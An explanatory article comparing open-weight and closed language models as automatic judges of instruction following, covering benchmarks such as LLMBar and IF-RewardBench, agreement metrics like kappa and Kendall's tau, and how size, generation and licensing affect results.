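# Open and closed language models as automatic evaluators

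## What a language-model judge is, and what open and closed mean

A language-model judge is a language model, together with its prompt, that grades or compares pieces of text, usually written by other language models. Developers use judges to rank chatbots on public leaderboards and to provide a training signal for new models. For years the usual judge was GPT-4, which people could use only through OpenAI's service. Researchers who replaced it with downloadable models such as Llama or Mistral mostly got worse grading, especially on whether a response followed its instructions.

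It is hard to tell how much of that gap is due to openness, partly because researchers use both "open" and "instruction following" in more than one sense.

### Why models grade text

A short program can grade a multiple-choice answer by comparing it with a key, but a summary or a travel plan has no key because many different texts would be acceptable. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the two older ways of grading such text. Human experts read closely and take context into account, but they cost a lot, they do not scale, and their verdicts vary. Automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that a text shares with a reference text. They are fast and perfectly consistent, but they do badly on stories or instructional writing, where a good answer may share few words with the reference. A language-model judge is an attempt to approximate an expert's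 reading at a cost close to that of an automatic metric.

Gu and colleagues write the procedure as E ← P(x ⊕ C). Here x is the material to grade, C is the context (mostly the prompt), ⊕ joins the two, P is the model, and E is the resulting evaluation, which may be a score, a choice, a label or a sentence. This makes the prompt part of the judge, so "GPT-4 as a judge" can refer to different judges. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) raised GPT-4's average accuracy on their test set from 77.2% to 85.4% without changing the model. They added a few grading rules to the prompt and had GPT-4 first write its own checking questions and reference answer.

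### A pairwise prompt and a pointwise prompt

In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives two responses and picks the better one. The example below shortens both the prompt Zeng and colleagues used and one of their test items.

```
Choose the output that follows the instruction better.
Reply "Output (a)" or "Output (b)" and nothing else.

Instruction: Find the surface area of a cube with side length 4.
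Output (a): 96
Output (b): To get the surface area of a cube, square the length
of one side and multiply by six. For a side s, the area is 6s².
```

The correct reply is `Output (a)`. The instruction is to find an area from a given length, and only Output (a), a bare "96", gives one. Output (b) is longer, better written and true, but it answers a different question.

In pointwise scoring the judge sees a single response and gives it a score or a pass/fail verdict:

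```
Score how well the output follows the instruction,
from 0 (worst) to 9 (best). Reply with the number only.

Instruction: Find the surface area of a cube with side length 4.
Output: To get the surface area of a cube, square the length
of one side and multiply by six. For a side s, the area is 6s².
```

A reasonable reply is `3`. Many prompts also include a rubric, meaning written criteria for what each score stands for.

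A pairwise judge has to choose even when both responses are bad, unless the prompt allows a tie, and its choice may depend on which response comes first (position bias). A pointwise judge scores each response separately, so order can't bias it, but it can give both the same score and leave them unranked. When Zeng and colleagues had ChatGPT score responses separately, it gave both members of a pair the same score in 41% to 62% of cases, depending on the type of item and the prompt. GPT-4 did so much less often, and with the plainest prompt it was 77.2% accurate in both formats.

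### Open weights, open data and open licences

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learns in training and uses to compute its output. An open-weight model ("open model" for short) is one whose weights anyone can download and run. A closed model is one that people can use only through its owner's service. The definition depends only on access to the weights, so a model can be open even if its developer keeps the training data secret or publishes the weights under a licence that forbids most commercial use.

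The French company Mistral has done nearly all of these things under one product name. Its smaller Mistral-7B and Mixtral models came with public weights under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence. Mistral Large began differently. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 1.0* documentation describes the release of 26 February 2024 as a model for enterprise use and lists no public weights; the research group Epoch AI, on its *Mistral Large 2 (Jul 2024)* page, labels that February model closed and its July successor open. The July model had 123 billion parameters, and Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 2.0* documentation gives its licence as the Mistral Research License. Willison, in *Mistral Large 2*, pointed out the catch: the licence covered research and non-commercial use, and a business had to go through the paid service. In the terms used here the July model is open-weight all the same. (Mistral's own catalogue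 files it under "Premier", a product label that tells a reader nothing about the weights.)

In December 2025, Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) announced the whole model family, including Mistral Large 3, under the open Apache 2.0 licence, but the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* entry records no information on the model's pretraining or fine-tuning data. Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the same index, called this "open-washing" and argued that nobody can properly evaluate a model's performance without documented data. I think this goes too far for judges, because testing a model against fresh human labels will show how well it grades, whatever it was trained on.

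The secrecy rules out checking whether an old, public test set was in the training data, and a judge trained on the answers will look better than it is.

Mistral Large 4 shows that a model can go from closed to open within a month. Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead*, reported on 6 October 2026 that the model was available only as a preview through Mistral's service, which made it closed. Mistral released the weights on 29 October. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral Large 4*, the licence is an adapted version of the permissive MIT licence and restricts only those who sell hosting of the model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, adds that Mistral trained the model for three more weeks between the preview and the release. Someone who graded responses with the preview in mid-October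 therefore cannot repeat the run exactly with the downloaded weights, which are a different snapshot, or fixed version, of the model.

This affects how to read older comparisons. *REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2024), a test of 38 models as judges, lists "mistral-large" as proprietary without giving a version or size. When the study appeared in October 2024, Mistral had not yet retired either the February or the July model, so the entry could mean either. The label is correct for the February model but wrong for the July model, which is open-weight. The missing size suggests the February model, since Mistral had published the July model's parameter count, but the study does not confirm this.

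### Two meanings of "instruction following"

Zeng and colleagues define instruction following as reading an open-ended instruction correctly and meeting its stated requirements. They distinguish it from general preference with an example they removed from their data. The instruction asks for a single yes-or-no question; one response asks about having lunch, the other about attending a meeting. Both comply, so choosing the lunch question is a matter of the labeller's taste. After they removed such cases, two experts agreed on 94% of a sample of response pairs, compared with the 63% agreement the paper cites for MT-Bench, a widely used set of rated chatbot answers. Instruction-following judging, which means deciding whether a response did what its instruction asked, therefore comes closer to having right answers than most grading does.

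The same phrase also applies to the judge, which must follow its own instructions, such as using a particular rubric, staying on a given scale, or printing one word. Judge compliance means obeying these instructions. A model can manage either task while failing the other.

Suppose a model is given the instruction "Give three tips for staying healthy" and responds with four good tips. The response breaks a constraint, which is a requirement that a grader can check separately. The grading prompt asks for `PASS` or `FAIL` and no other text. One judge replies, "The response is helpful but offers four tips where the user wanted three." This correctly identifies the error, but it is a parse failure because the program that collects verdicts finds neither word in the reply. A second judge replies `PASS`, which follows the required format but is the wrong verdict.

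How evaluators handle unreadable replies can change a judge's score substantially. Suppose a pairwise judge gives 100 replies, of which 80 are readable and 68 are correct. Its accuracy is 85% if the evaluator drops the unreadable replies, 68% if they count as errors, and 78% on average if the evaluator replaces each with a coin toss. A low score may therefore reflect poor judgement or poor formatting. A stricter output format may fix the formatting but will not improve the judgement.

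### Measures of agreement

Testing a judge against trusted labels, usually human ones, is called meta-evaluation. The standard procedure for pairwise judges is to run every pair twice, swapping the order of the responses, and average the accuracy over both orders. Guessing at random or always picking the first response gives 50%.

Positional agreement is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the same response in both orders. A pair on which the judge flips contributes one right and one wrong verdict, so with averaged accuracy A and positional agreement G, the share of pairs that the judge gets right in both orders is A − (1 − G)/2. Zeng and colleagues asked Falcon-180B-Chat, a large open model, to reason before choosing. Its accuracy was 51.7% and its positional agreement 12%, so it got fewer than 8% of pairs right in both orders and flipped on 88%.

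However, a judge can have high agreement and still usually pick the wrong response. On items like the cube question, where the wrong response is a polished answer to a similar instruction, Llama-2-70B-Chat with a plain prompt picked the same response in 87.3% of pairs but had an accuracy of 19%.

Pass/fail verdicts need other measures, because passes usually outnumber failures. Suppose humans and a judge both grade 100 responses:

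| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Humans pass | 78 | 2 | 80 |
| Humans fail | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Raw agreement is 78 + 8, or 86%. Two graders who passed 80% and 90% of responses at random would both pass a response 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time and both fail it 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of the time, so chance agreement is 74%. Cohen's kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here is (0.86 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.46. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

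Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's accuracy on each class. This judge correctly classifies 78 of the 80 good responses (97.5%) but only 8 of the 20 bad ones (40%), so its balanced accuracy is 68.75%. It is lenient, meaning that it passes more responses than are good according to the trusted labels.

F1 for a class is the harmonic mean of recall, the share of the class's members that the judge found, and precision, the share of the judge's verdicts for that class that were right. For passes, recall is 97.5% and precision is 78 out of 90, so F1 is about 0.92. For failures, recall is 40% and precision is 8 out of 10, so F1 is 0.53. A study that reports only F1 for passes can make a weak judge look excellent. In this example, a judge that passed everything would have an F1 of 0.89 for passes, but an F1 of 0 for failures and a kappa of 0.

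Kappa also depends on the mix of good and bad responses. If the same judge graded 50 good and 50 bad responses, with its accuracy on each kind unchanged, raw agreement would fall from 86% to about 69% and kappa from 0.46 to about 0.38, while balanced accuracy would stay the same. Kappas from two datasets with different pass rates are therefore a poor basis for ranking two judges.

In some tests, the judge ranks several responses. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), for instance, records the preferences among several responses to each instruction and checks whether a judge can put them in order. Kendall's tau suits this task. It is the number of pairs that two rankings order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. If humans rank four responses A, B, C, D and the judge ranks them A, C, B, D, the rankings agree on five of six pairs and tau is (5 − 1)/6,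 or 0.67. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Variants of tau treat tied scores differently.

### Openness, size and date

None of these measures explains why one judge beats another. In the results of Liu and colleagues, the 13 models listed as proprietary average 78.0% accuracy, and the 25 open models average 66.2%. This difference of about 12 points can't be attributed to openness alone, because model size may also contribute. The open models range from 2 billion to 405 billion parameters, and 13 of the 25 have 13 billion or fewer. The results give no sizes for the closed models.

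The Llama models, all open and from Meta, give an idea of how much size and release date can affect scores. Llama 3.1 scored 67.0% at 8 billion parameters and 82.9% at 70 billion. Llama 2, released in 2023, scored 62.9% at 70 billion. Both differences are larger than the gap between the average scores of closed and open models.

Dropping the small open models does not help much either. The nine open models with at least 70 billion parameters average 75.9%, which narrows the gap to about 2 points, but the closed group still includes cheap, light models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Nobody can match the two groups properly without published sizes. Release dates are public, and they matter a great deal because a comparison from 2023 or 2024 describes the models of that year. On Epoch AI's general capability index, for example, Mistral Large 2 ranked 4th of 68 models at its release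 in July 2024 and now ranks 176th of 247.

Publishing a model's weights does not change what the model computes, which is another, simpler reason to doubt that openness itself lowers a judge's accuracy. Mistral's July 2024 model would have given the same verdicts if the company had kept the weights private. If open judges grade worse, the cause must be something that often accompanies openness, such as smaller size, an older generation or less training after the initial stage. A fair test would hold those factors constant, but closed developers seldom publish enough information for anyone to do so. Researchers can instead compare the best open and best closed judges available on a given date, using the same prompt and items. That comparison will not isolate a cause, but it is enough for someone who has to choose a judge.

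## Pairwise tests of whether a response followed its instruction

A direct way to compare judges on instruction following is to give them the same pairs of responses, where only one response in each pair did what its instruction asked. Zeng and colleagues published LLMBar, a set of such pairs, in 2023 and tested five models on it. In 2024 Liu and colleagues tested 38 models on the same pairs and two other datasets. Newer models have since replaced nearly all of these judges, so the rankings are out of date. The two studies still show how wide the gap between open and closed models was in 2023 and how much it had narrowed a year later.

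### The pairs in LLMBar

Of LLMBar's 419 pairs, 100 form the natural set. Zeng and colleagues drew these from two existing collections of human preferences and discarded or rewrote any pair in which neither response was objectively better. One instruction asked for an inversion of "The trees were covered with snow." The responses were a negation and the nonsensical "The snow was covered with trees." The researchers changed the instruction to ask for a syntactic inversion and replaced the second response with "Covered with snow were the trees," so that the pair had one right answer.

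The other 319 pairs form the adversarial set, where the wrong response tends to look better than the right one. The researchers produced the wrong responses in four ways:

| Subset | Pairs | Where the wrong response came from |
|---|---:|---|
| Neighbor | 134 | A good answer to a similar instruction from the same dataset |
| GPTInst | 92 | ChatGPT's answer to a similar instruction that GPT-4 wrote |
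| GPTOut | 47 | GPT-4's attempt at a plausible but unhelpful answer |
| Manual | 46 | The researchers' own constructions |

The question about the cube with side length 4 is a Neighbor pair. A program searched the dataset for the most similar instruction below a similarity threshold and found one asking how to calculate a cube's surface area in general. The polished formula was the dataset's answer to that instruction. The other response came from a weak model, LLaMA-7B, which answered the original question with 144. The researchers corrected this to 96 by hand.

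A Manual pair is a clearer example of the problem. The instruction is "What happened on October 1, 2017 in Catalonia?" One response reads, in full, "There was an independence referendum." The other begins, "On October 1, 2017, Catalonia was located in the northeastern part of Spain," and goes on to describe the region's language, economy and independence movement. It is fluent, detailed and on topic, but it never says what happened that day. A judge that rewards detail picks this longer response, even though checking both against the question would favor the short one.

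Zeng and colleagues ran four ChatGPT-based judges on each candidate pair in both orders, which gave eight verdicts. They dropped the pair if most of the verdicts were right, then checked and edited the remaining pairs by hand. Two experts who had not worked on the pairs later labelled a sample of 60 adversarial ones and agreed on 57 (95%).

### The scores in 2023

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over both orders of the two responses. With the plain prompt, the judge only has to choose a response. With the fuller prompt, which the researchers call Rules+Metrics+Reference, the judge must put following the instruction ahead of detail and treat extra material as a fault. It must also write up to three checking questions and its own answer to the instruction before it chooses.

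| Judge | Access | Natural, plain prompt | Adversarial, plain prompt | Adversarial, fuller prompt |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | closed | 93.5 | 73.1 | 82.8 |
| PaLM2 | closed | 82.0 | 60.7 | 69.5 |
| ChatGPT | closed | 79.0 | 32.0 | 38.9 |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | open | 77.0 | 32.6 | 43.4 |
| Falcon-180B-Chat | open | 76.0 | 47.6 | 51.3 |

In 2023, the advantage of closed judges over open ones came mostly from GPT-4, which was well ahead of every other judge. ChatGPT, also closed, did no better than LLaMA-2 on the adversarial pairs, and Google's PaLM2 scored between those two and GPT-4. The adversarial pairs put ChatGPT at a disadvantage because the researchers had filtered them against it. They did not filter the natural pairs this way, but GPT-4 still led the next judge by more than 11 points on those pairs, while ChatGPT led LLaMA-2 by only two.

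Earlier test sets had largely hidden this. Zeng and colleagues ran the same judges, except Falcon, on three collections of ordinary preference labels, including MT-Bench, and found that different models and prompts scored about the same. Anyone who had tested a judge only on those collections could reasonably have concluded that a cheaper model was good enough.

### How a judge scores below chance

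Random guessing would score 50%, so a judge that scores 32% must be picking up on real differences between the responses and consistently drawing the wrong conclusion from them. Accuracy and positional agreement together show how often this happened. With the plain prompt, LLaMA-2 chose the wrong response in both orders on 55% of adversarial pairs, chose the right one in both orders on 20%, and changed its choice when the order was reversed on the remaining 25%.

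The likely reason is that length, fluency and tidy formatting usually accompany good answers. A judge that relies on them can do well on natural pairs, as LLaMA-2 did with 77%. In the adversarial set, the wrong response has these qualities, so relying on them pushes accuracy below 50%. LLaMA-2 did worst on the Neighbor pairs, where a weak model wrote the right response and a stronger writer wrote the wrong one. It scored 19% on these, compared with 55% on the GPTOut pairs.

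Falcon's scores near 50% have another cause. It mostly chose responses by their position, which gives a score of about 50%. With the plain prompt, it changed its choice on 60% of adversarial pairs when the two responses were swapped. With chain-of-thought prompting, which made it reason before choosing, its positional agreement across the whole test was the 12% mentioned earlier.

The filtering lowered some scores further. It kept a candidate pair only if at most four of the eight ChatGPT verdicts were right, so those ChatGPT judges could not have averaged more than 50% on the remaining pairs before the hand edits. Any model that tended to choose the same responses as ChatGPT would have lost points too. The scores don't show how much of LLaMA-2's result comes from the filtering and how much from the way the researchers built the pairs.

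Zeng and colleagues point out that the results may also be biased in favour of GPT-4, which wrote the wrong responses in the GPTOut subset and might recognise their faults more easily. Its scores show little sign of this, since GPTOut was its worst subset with the fuller prompt, at 72.3%.

### Thirty-eight models in 2024

Liu and colleagues gave all 38 models the same short prompt, which was Zeng's plain prompt with the grading rules added. They used four datasets:

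| Dataset | Pairs | Average instruction length (words) | Human agreement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLMBar natural | 100 | 53 | 90% |
| LLMBar adversarial | 319 | 27 | 95% |
| MT-Bench | 200 | 59 | 81% |
| InstruSum | 411 | 1,150 | 100% |

InstruSum tasks require a summary of a news article that meets a particular request, and the article counts towards the instruction's length. Annotator agreement is 100% because the researchers kept only pairs on which every annotator agreed.

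A selection of the results follows, with accuracy in percent. The last column averages the four datasets with equal weight.

| Judge | Access | LLMBar natural | LLMBar adversarial | Average of four |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | closed | 97.5 | 84.5 | 85.7 |
| o1-mini | closed | 92.5 | 88.6 | 85.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | open | 94.0 | 83.1 | 84.5 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | closed | 95.5 | 79.3 | 84.2 |
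| Llama 3.1 70B | open | 90.5 | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | open | 80.5 | 58.9 | 70.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | open | 78.0 | 50.9 | 67.0 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | open | 83.0 | 37.3 | 65.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | closed | 82.5 | 36.4 | 63.8 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | open | 64.5 | 48.0 | 59.8 |

The best open judge was now about one point behind the best closed judge, and ahead of 11 of the 13 models that Liu and colleagues list as proprietary. With this many pairs, sampling error on each average is roughly one point, so the order of the top four is unreliable. Of the 25 open models, 14 beat GPT-3.5 Turbo, the newer version of ChatGPT's model. One of them, GLM-4-9B, averaged 72.0% with only 9 billion parameters.

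The small open judges Mistral 7B and Mixtral, both popular because they were cheap to run, trailed GPT-4o by 26 and 15 points respectively. The "mistral-large" entry, whose version is uncertain, averaged 79.9%, about level with Claude 3 Opus. A researcher who tried only Mistral 7B in 2024 and another who tried only Llama 3.1 405B would have reached opposite conclusions about open judges.

The two studies calculate their adversarial scores slightly differently. Zeng and colleagues weight the four subsets equally, while Liu and colleagues seem to pool all 319 pairs. With the grading rules, LLaMA-2-70B scored 37.1% in the earlier study. Pooling that study's pairs lowers the score to 32.7%, close to the 32.4% in the later one.

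### Size, generation and tuning

The three Llama 3.1 models come from one developer and one release, so comparing them isolates the effect of size fairly well. Average scores rose by 16 points from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 70-billion one, but by less than two points from there to the 405-billion one. The first gain was 28 points on the adversarial pairs and between 10 and 13 points on the other three datasets. On MT-Bench, the 405B model did slightly worse than the 70B model.

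Model generation mattered about as much. At 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 averaged 20 percentage points more than Llama 2, though Llama 3 had already achieved most of that gain, averaging 79.6%. On adversarial pairs, scores rose from 32.4% for Llama 2 to 79.3% for Llama 3.1, level with the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

The results also happen to show the effect of tuning, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Tülu 2 and Meta's assistant version of Llama 2 share a base model but were tuned on different instruction data. At 70 billion parameters, Tülu 2 scored 58.0% on adversarial pairs and Llama 2 scored 32.4%, so a large part of Llama 2's failure must have come from Meta's tuning. At 13 billion parameters, however, the two models' average scores were within a point of each other.

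Extra training in grading could help or hurt. Prometheus 2, a version of Mixtral fine-tuned to judge, did a little better than Mixtral on the natural pairs and on MT-Bench but scored 22 points lower on the adversarial pairs. OffsetBias, an open 8-billion-parameter judge trained to resist common grading biases, scored 79.9% on the adversarial pairs, compared with 43.6% for its base model, Llama 3 8B. It matched 2023's GPT-4 on these pairs, where open judges had done worst, and is small enough to run on a single graphics card. It also improved by 13 points on InstruSum, so its gains were not limited to LLMBar.

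### What a better prompt can fix

Zeng and colleagues had already found that adding only the grading rules to the prompt raised GPT-4's score on adversarial pairs from 73.1% to 80.8%. With the rules still in place, asking it to reason before choosing lowered the score to 76.6%. They observed that the written reasoning often favoured the superficially better response even more strongly. This finding applies to models prompted to reason, whereas o1-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason, had the highest adversarial score of all 38 models in the 2024 results.

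Having the judge write its own answer first helps only if the judge can get the answer right. One of Zeng's extra tests used pairs of answers to two-digit additions in base nine. GPT-4 scored 21.3% when given only the rules, presumably because the ordinary base-ten sum looked correct. It scored 93.5% when it also wrote checking questions and its own answer. With the same change, ChatGPT scored about 50%.

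Liu and colleagues ran 15 prompting procedures on the 25 open models and measured each model's largest gain over the short prompt. Mistral 7B gained up to 9.4 points, Llama 3 8B 8.7, Llama 3.1 70B 2.9 and Llama 3.1 405B 3.2. Weaker models tended to gain more, but the pattern was loose (a rank correlation of −0.46), and Yi-1.5-9B, a middling model, gained the least.

These gains are also probably overstated, because the researchers picked the best procedure for each dataset after seeing the scores, and the highest of 14 noisy results will usually beat the baseline somewhat by luck. Better prompting narrowed the gap between small and large judges, but even taken at face value, the gain would lift Mistral 7B only to 69.2%, still far below Llama 3.1 70B with the short prompt.

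The best procedure also depended on the model. PRePair, in which the judge analyses each response separately before comparing them, had the highest average across the open models and worked particularly well with the weak ones. When each procedure was paired with its best model, PRePair came only seventh, behind the procedure that combines checking questions with a self-written answer. Chain of thought and most of the elaborate procedures, including simulated debates between several judges, were slightly worse than the short prompt on average.

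The ranking of the models, however, hardly changed. Their order with the short prompt had a rank correlation of 0.98 with their order averaged over all 15 procedures. One sensible prompt is therefore enough to tell which of two models is the better judge, provided both receive it, but using different prompts can reverse the result. With the prompt from AlpacaEval, a popular chatbot leaderboard, GPT-4o scored 70.2% on adversarial pairs, 9 points below Llama 3.1 70B with the short prompt.

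Prompt wording may matter less for recent judges, at least on simpler tasks. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports accuracy between 96.0% and 96.8% across three levels of prompt detail when judges classified answers as accurate or not. GLM-5.3, a successor to the open GLM-4-9B, scored 96.7%, and the closed Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 96.5%. Most of the items were easy, however. Accuracy was only 62% to 66% on items labelled ambiguous, where the longest prompt gained points but lost about as many on items where the labels nearly agreed.

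### Results from 2025 and 2026

LLMBar was still in use in 2026, when *VERA* reported adversarial scores on it for judges trained from two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. After ordinary training on grading examples, they scored 56% and 55%, barely better than chance. After further rounds of training focused on their likely errors, they reached 65.0% and 70.2%. The larger judge's score is within three points of GPT-4's 2023 score with the plain prompt, but 12 or 13 points below GPT-4's score with the fuller prompt. Because the GPT-4 scores date from 2023, this comparison doesn't show how far the trained judges are from a current closed judge.

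The extra rounds also had a price. On the safety part of another test, RewardBench 2, the smaller judge fell from 81% to 50%.

*VERA* also collects published scores from RewardBench 2's section on precise instruction following, where a judge must pick the best of four responses and random guessing scores 25%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 61.9%. A specialised judge built on the open Qwen2.5-72B scored 54.4%, the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and well above GPT-4.1 (39.7%) and GPT-4o (33.1%). The comparison favours the open model because it was specialised for judging, while the closed models are general-purpose. The closed models' scores differ by almost 29 points, so a recommendation to use a closed model is of little use unless it names the model.

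General models from both groups meet on equal terms in a test by Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*. It needs no human labels. A judge compares every pair among six responses to each question, in both orders, and the test counts how often the two verdicts contradict each other. On precise instruction following, with responses from six models of differing ability, the rates of contradiction were:

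| Judge | Access | Contradictory verdicts |
|---|---|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | closed | 8.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | open | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | open | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | open | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | closed | 20.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | open | 22.9% |
| GPT-5 Chat | closed | 23.2% |

The six closed models averaged 17% and the seven open ones 18%. When one model wrote all six responses, which made them harder to tell apart, the averages rose to 42% and 45%. The best judge in both cases was closed, but closed and open models did not differ much overall.

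Consistency is weaker evidence than accuracy, because a judge can be consistently wrong, as LLaMA-2 was. To check for this, Feng and colleagues ran the same 13 models on LLMBar's adversarial pairs. Models that contradicted themselves more also made more errors on these pairs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. This supports using the consistency test to separate good judges from bad ones, though it can't show which of two models with similar contradiction rates is better.

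In the same test, the 7B version of Prometheus 2 gave contradictory judgments on 55% of the hard instruction-following pairs, compared with 65% for the Mistral model it is based on. On the easier pairs, both did so about 37% of the time.

Some researchers now use LLMBar without any closed judge. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) tests five open models on LLMBar's pairs, including OLMo 3 7B, Qwen3-30B and Llama 4 Scout. Each model judges every pair under six conditions, and the study records the verdict and the probability the model assigns to each verdict.

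### What these pairs cannot measure

These tests require the judge to choose between two responses, and exactly one is the correct choice. In ordinary use, both responses may follow the instruction, or neither may. A judge could do well on LLMBar and still approve a bad response when shown that response alone.

The adversarial instructions are also short, averaging 27 words, and most ask for a single thing. Real instructions may specify a length, a format, an audience and several points to cover. InstruSum's inputs are much longer, but they consist mostly of the article to be summarised.

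Another difficulty is that later models may have been trained on the pairs and their labels, which Zeng and colleagues put online in 2023. Prompts can also give away the answers. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) supplies a rubric for the Neighbor pairs that includes checking that a response solves the stated task and "not a similar neighbor". This warning makes the test easier than it was for the judges in 2023.

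Zeng and colleagues built a harder kind of pair. They took instructions with two responses, added a wording requirement that only the plainer response happened to meet, and stated that this requirement took priority over everything else. GPT-4 picked the right response 46.6% of the time with the grading rules and 55.6% with the fuller prompt. With the fuller prompt, PaLM2 and ChatGPT reached 29.2%, and LLaMA-2 reached 20.2%. The best judge of 2023 was close to chance on requirements that a short program could have checked. A pairwise verdict also doesn't show which requirement a judge overlooked. Later tests such as *IF-RewardBench* and *RubricEval* address this by looking at requirements one at a time.

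## Tests that check each requirement separately

Three tests from 2026, *IF-RewardBench*, *RubricEval* and *MCJudgeBench*, require the judge to give a separate verdict on each constraint in an instruction. Their results for open judges seem to conflict. Every closed judge beat every open one in *IF-RewardBench*, but an open model beat GPT-5.1 in *RubricEval*.

### From picking a winner to working through a checklist

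*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of a checklist. The instruction asks for two grammatical sentences without the letter "e", and the response is "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." Human annotators marked it "yes" for having exactly two sentences, "no" for avoiding the letter "e" and "yes" for being grammatical. The checklist therefore shows which of the three constraints the response broke.

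A program can check whether a response contains the letter "e" more reliably than any judge. According to *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the first constraint benchmarks used programs as checkers. IFEval, from 2023, contained 25 types of constraint that a short program can test, such as a word count or a required keyword. No program can reliably check whether a reply keeps a friendly tone or suits an audience, so later benchmarks such as InFoBench gave a language-model judge a list of yes-or-no questions. Checking by program is also difficult when a constraint applies to only part of a response. If the instruction asks for ten titles of at most eight words each, the program must first identify which lines are titles.

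Training is another reason to check requirements separately. Developers often sample several responses to one instruction and reward the better ones, so they need to rank them all, including those that are only partly right. A checklist helps by giving partial credit. However, each wrong verdict changes a response's score, so the judge's mistakes add up.

*LIFT* (2026), a benchmark and training set from October, points out that a response can satisfy every constraint on a checklist without doing the task. For example, a 200-word text in three paragraphs may meet all the format requirements of a requested cover letter and still not be a cover letter. *LIFT* therefore scores the required content as well as the format.

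### How IF-RewardBench ranks responses

*IF-RewardBench*, from March 2026, contains 842 instructions and 6,011 responses. Of the instructions, 393 are single requests, 202 come at the end of a longer conversation, and 247 include a system prompt, which is a set of standing directions that a developer gives the model before the user writes anything. Each instruction has 5.4 constraints on average. Sixteen models wrote the responses, but all the responses to any one instruction came from the same model, so an evaluator can't use differences between models' writing styles to guess which response is better.

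Where an instruction came with a checking program, the researchers used the program's results. For the rest, two of 22 trained students judged each response independently, and an inspector resolved disagreements. The students in each pair agreed 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.67. In a later round, annotators rechecked the labels and agreed with the final versions 95% of the time, with a kappa of 0.87.

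The researchers then had to decide which responses were better than others. Counting followed constraints would treat all constraints as equally important, which users may not. They used a stricter rule based on Pareto dominance: one response is better than another only if it follows every constraint that the other follows and at least one more. Take four responses to an instruction with three constraints:

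| Response | Constraint 1 | Constraint 2 | Constraint 3 | Share followed |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| A | followed | followed | followed | 3/3 |
| B | followed | followed | violated | 2/3 |
| C | violated | followed | violated | 1/3 |
| D | violated | violated | followed | 1/3 |

A is better than B, C and D, and B is better than C. B follows more constraints than D, but the rule doesn't rank them because D follows the one constraint that B breaks. It doesn't rank C and D either. In what the researchers call a preference graph, each response is a point and each of the four preferences is an arrow from the worse response to the better one.

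Annotators then removed doubtful arrows, such as those where both responses broke the same constraint but the "worse" one broke it less badly. They kept 71.2% of the arrows, or about 11 per instruction.

In the main task, the judge receives one response and the full checklist, and writes an explanation and a verdict for every constraint. The response's score is the share of constraints the judge marks as followed. Kendall's tau measures how well these scores reproduce the arrows. The table also gives F1 separately for followed and violated constraints. The human row comes from annotators who had not worked on the labels.

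| Judge | Access | F1, followed | F1, violated | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Humans | – | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | closed | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | closed | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.572 |
| GPT-5.1 | closed | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| GPT-5-mini | closed | 0.897 | 0.628 | 0.519 |
| GLM-4.6 | open | 0.880 | 0.531 | 0.422 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | open | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
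| QwQ-32B | open | 0.865 | 0.455 | 0.356 |
| Qwen-3-32B | open | 0.853 | 0.336 | 0.285 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | open | 0.845 | 0.335 | 0.238 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | open | 0.751 | 0.297 | 0.089 |

The full results cover four closed and ten open general-purpose models. All four closed models outperform the open ones, including GPT-5-mini, a light model that OpenAI sells at a lower price. The strongest models in both groups date from late 2025, so the age of the open models doesn't explain the gap. The same judges scored much closer together on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, where DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 88.1% and GPT-5-mini 85.3%.

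### Missed violations

As judges, GPT-5.1 and GLM-4.6 are almost level on followed constraints, with F1 scores of 0.887 and 0.880. The gap is about eleven times as large on violated constraints, where they score 0.610 and 0.531.

Even the high scores on followed constraints are less impressive than they look. Annotators marked 74.6% of the constraints as followed, so a one-line program that always answers "followed" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.746. Its F1 for followed constraints is

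2 × 0.746 × 1 / (0.746 + 1) ≈ 0.855.

Its F1 for violated constraints is zero. Qwen-3-32B, which reads the response and writes out its reasoning, scores 0.853 on followed constraints and 0.336 on violated ones. Seven of the ten open judges, but none of the closed ones, score below 0.855 on followed constraints.

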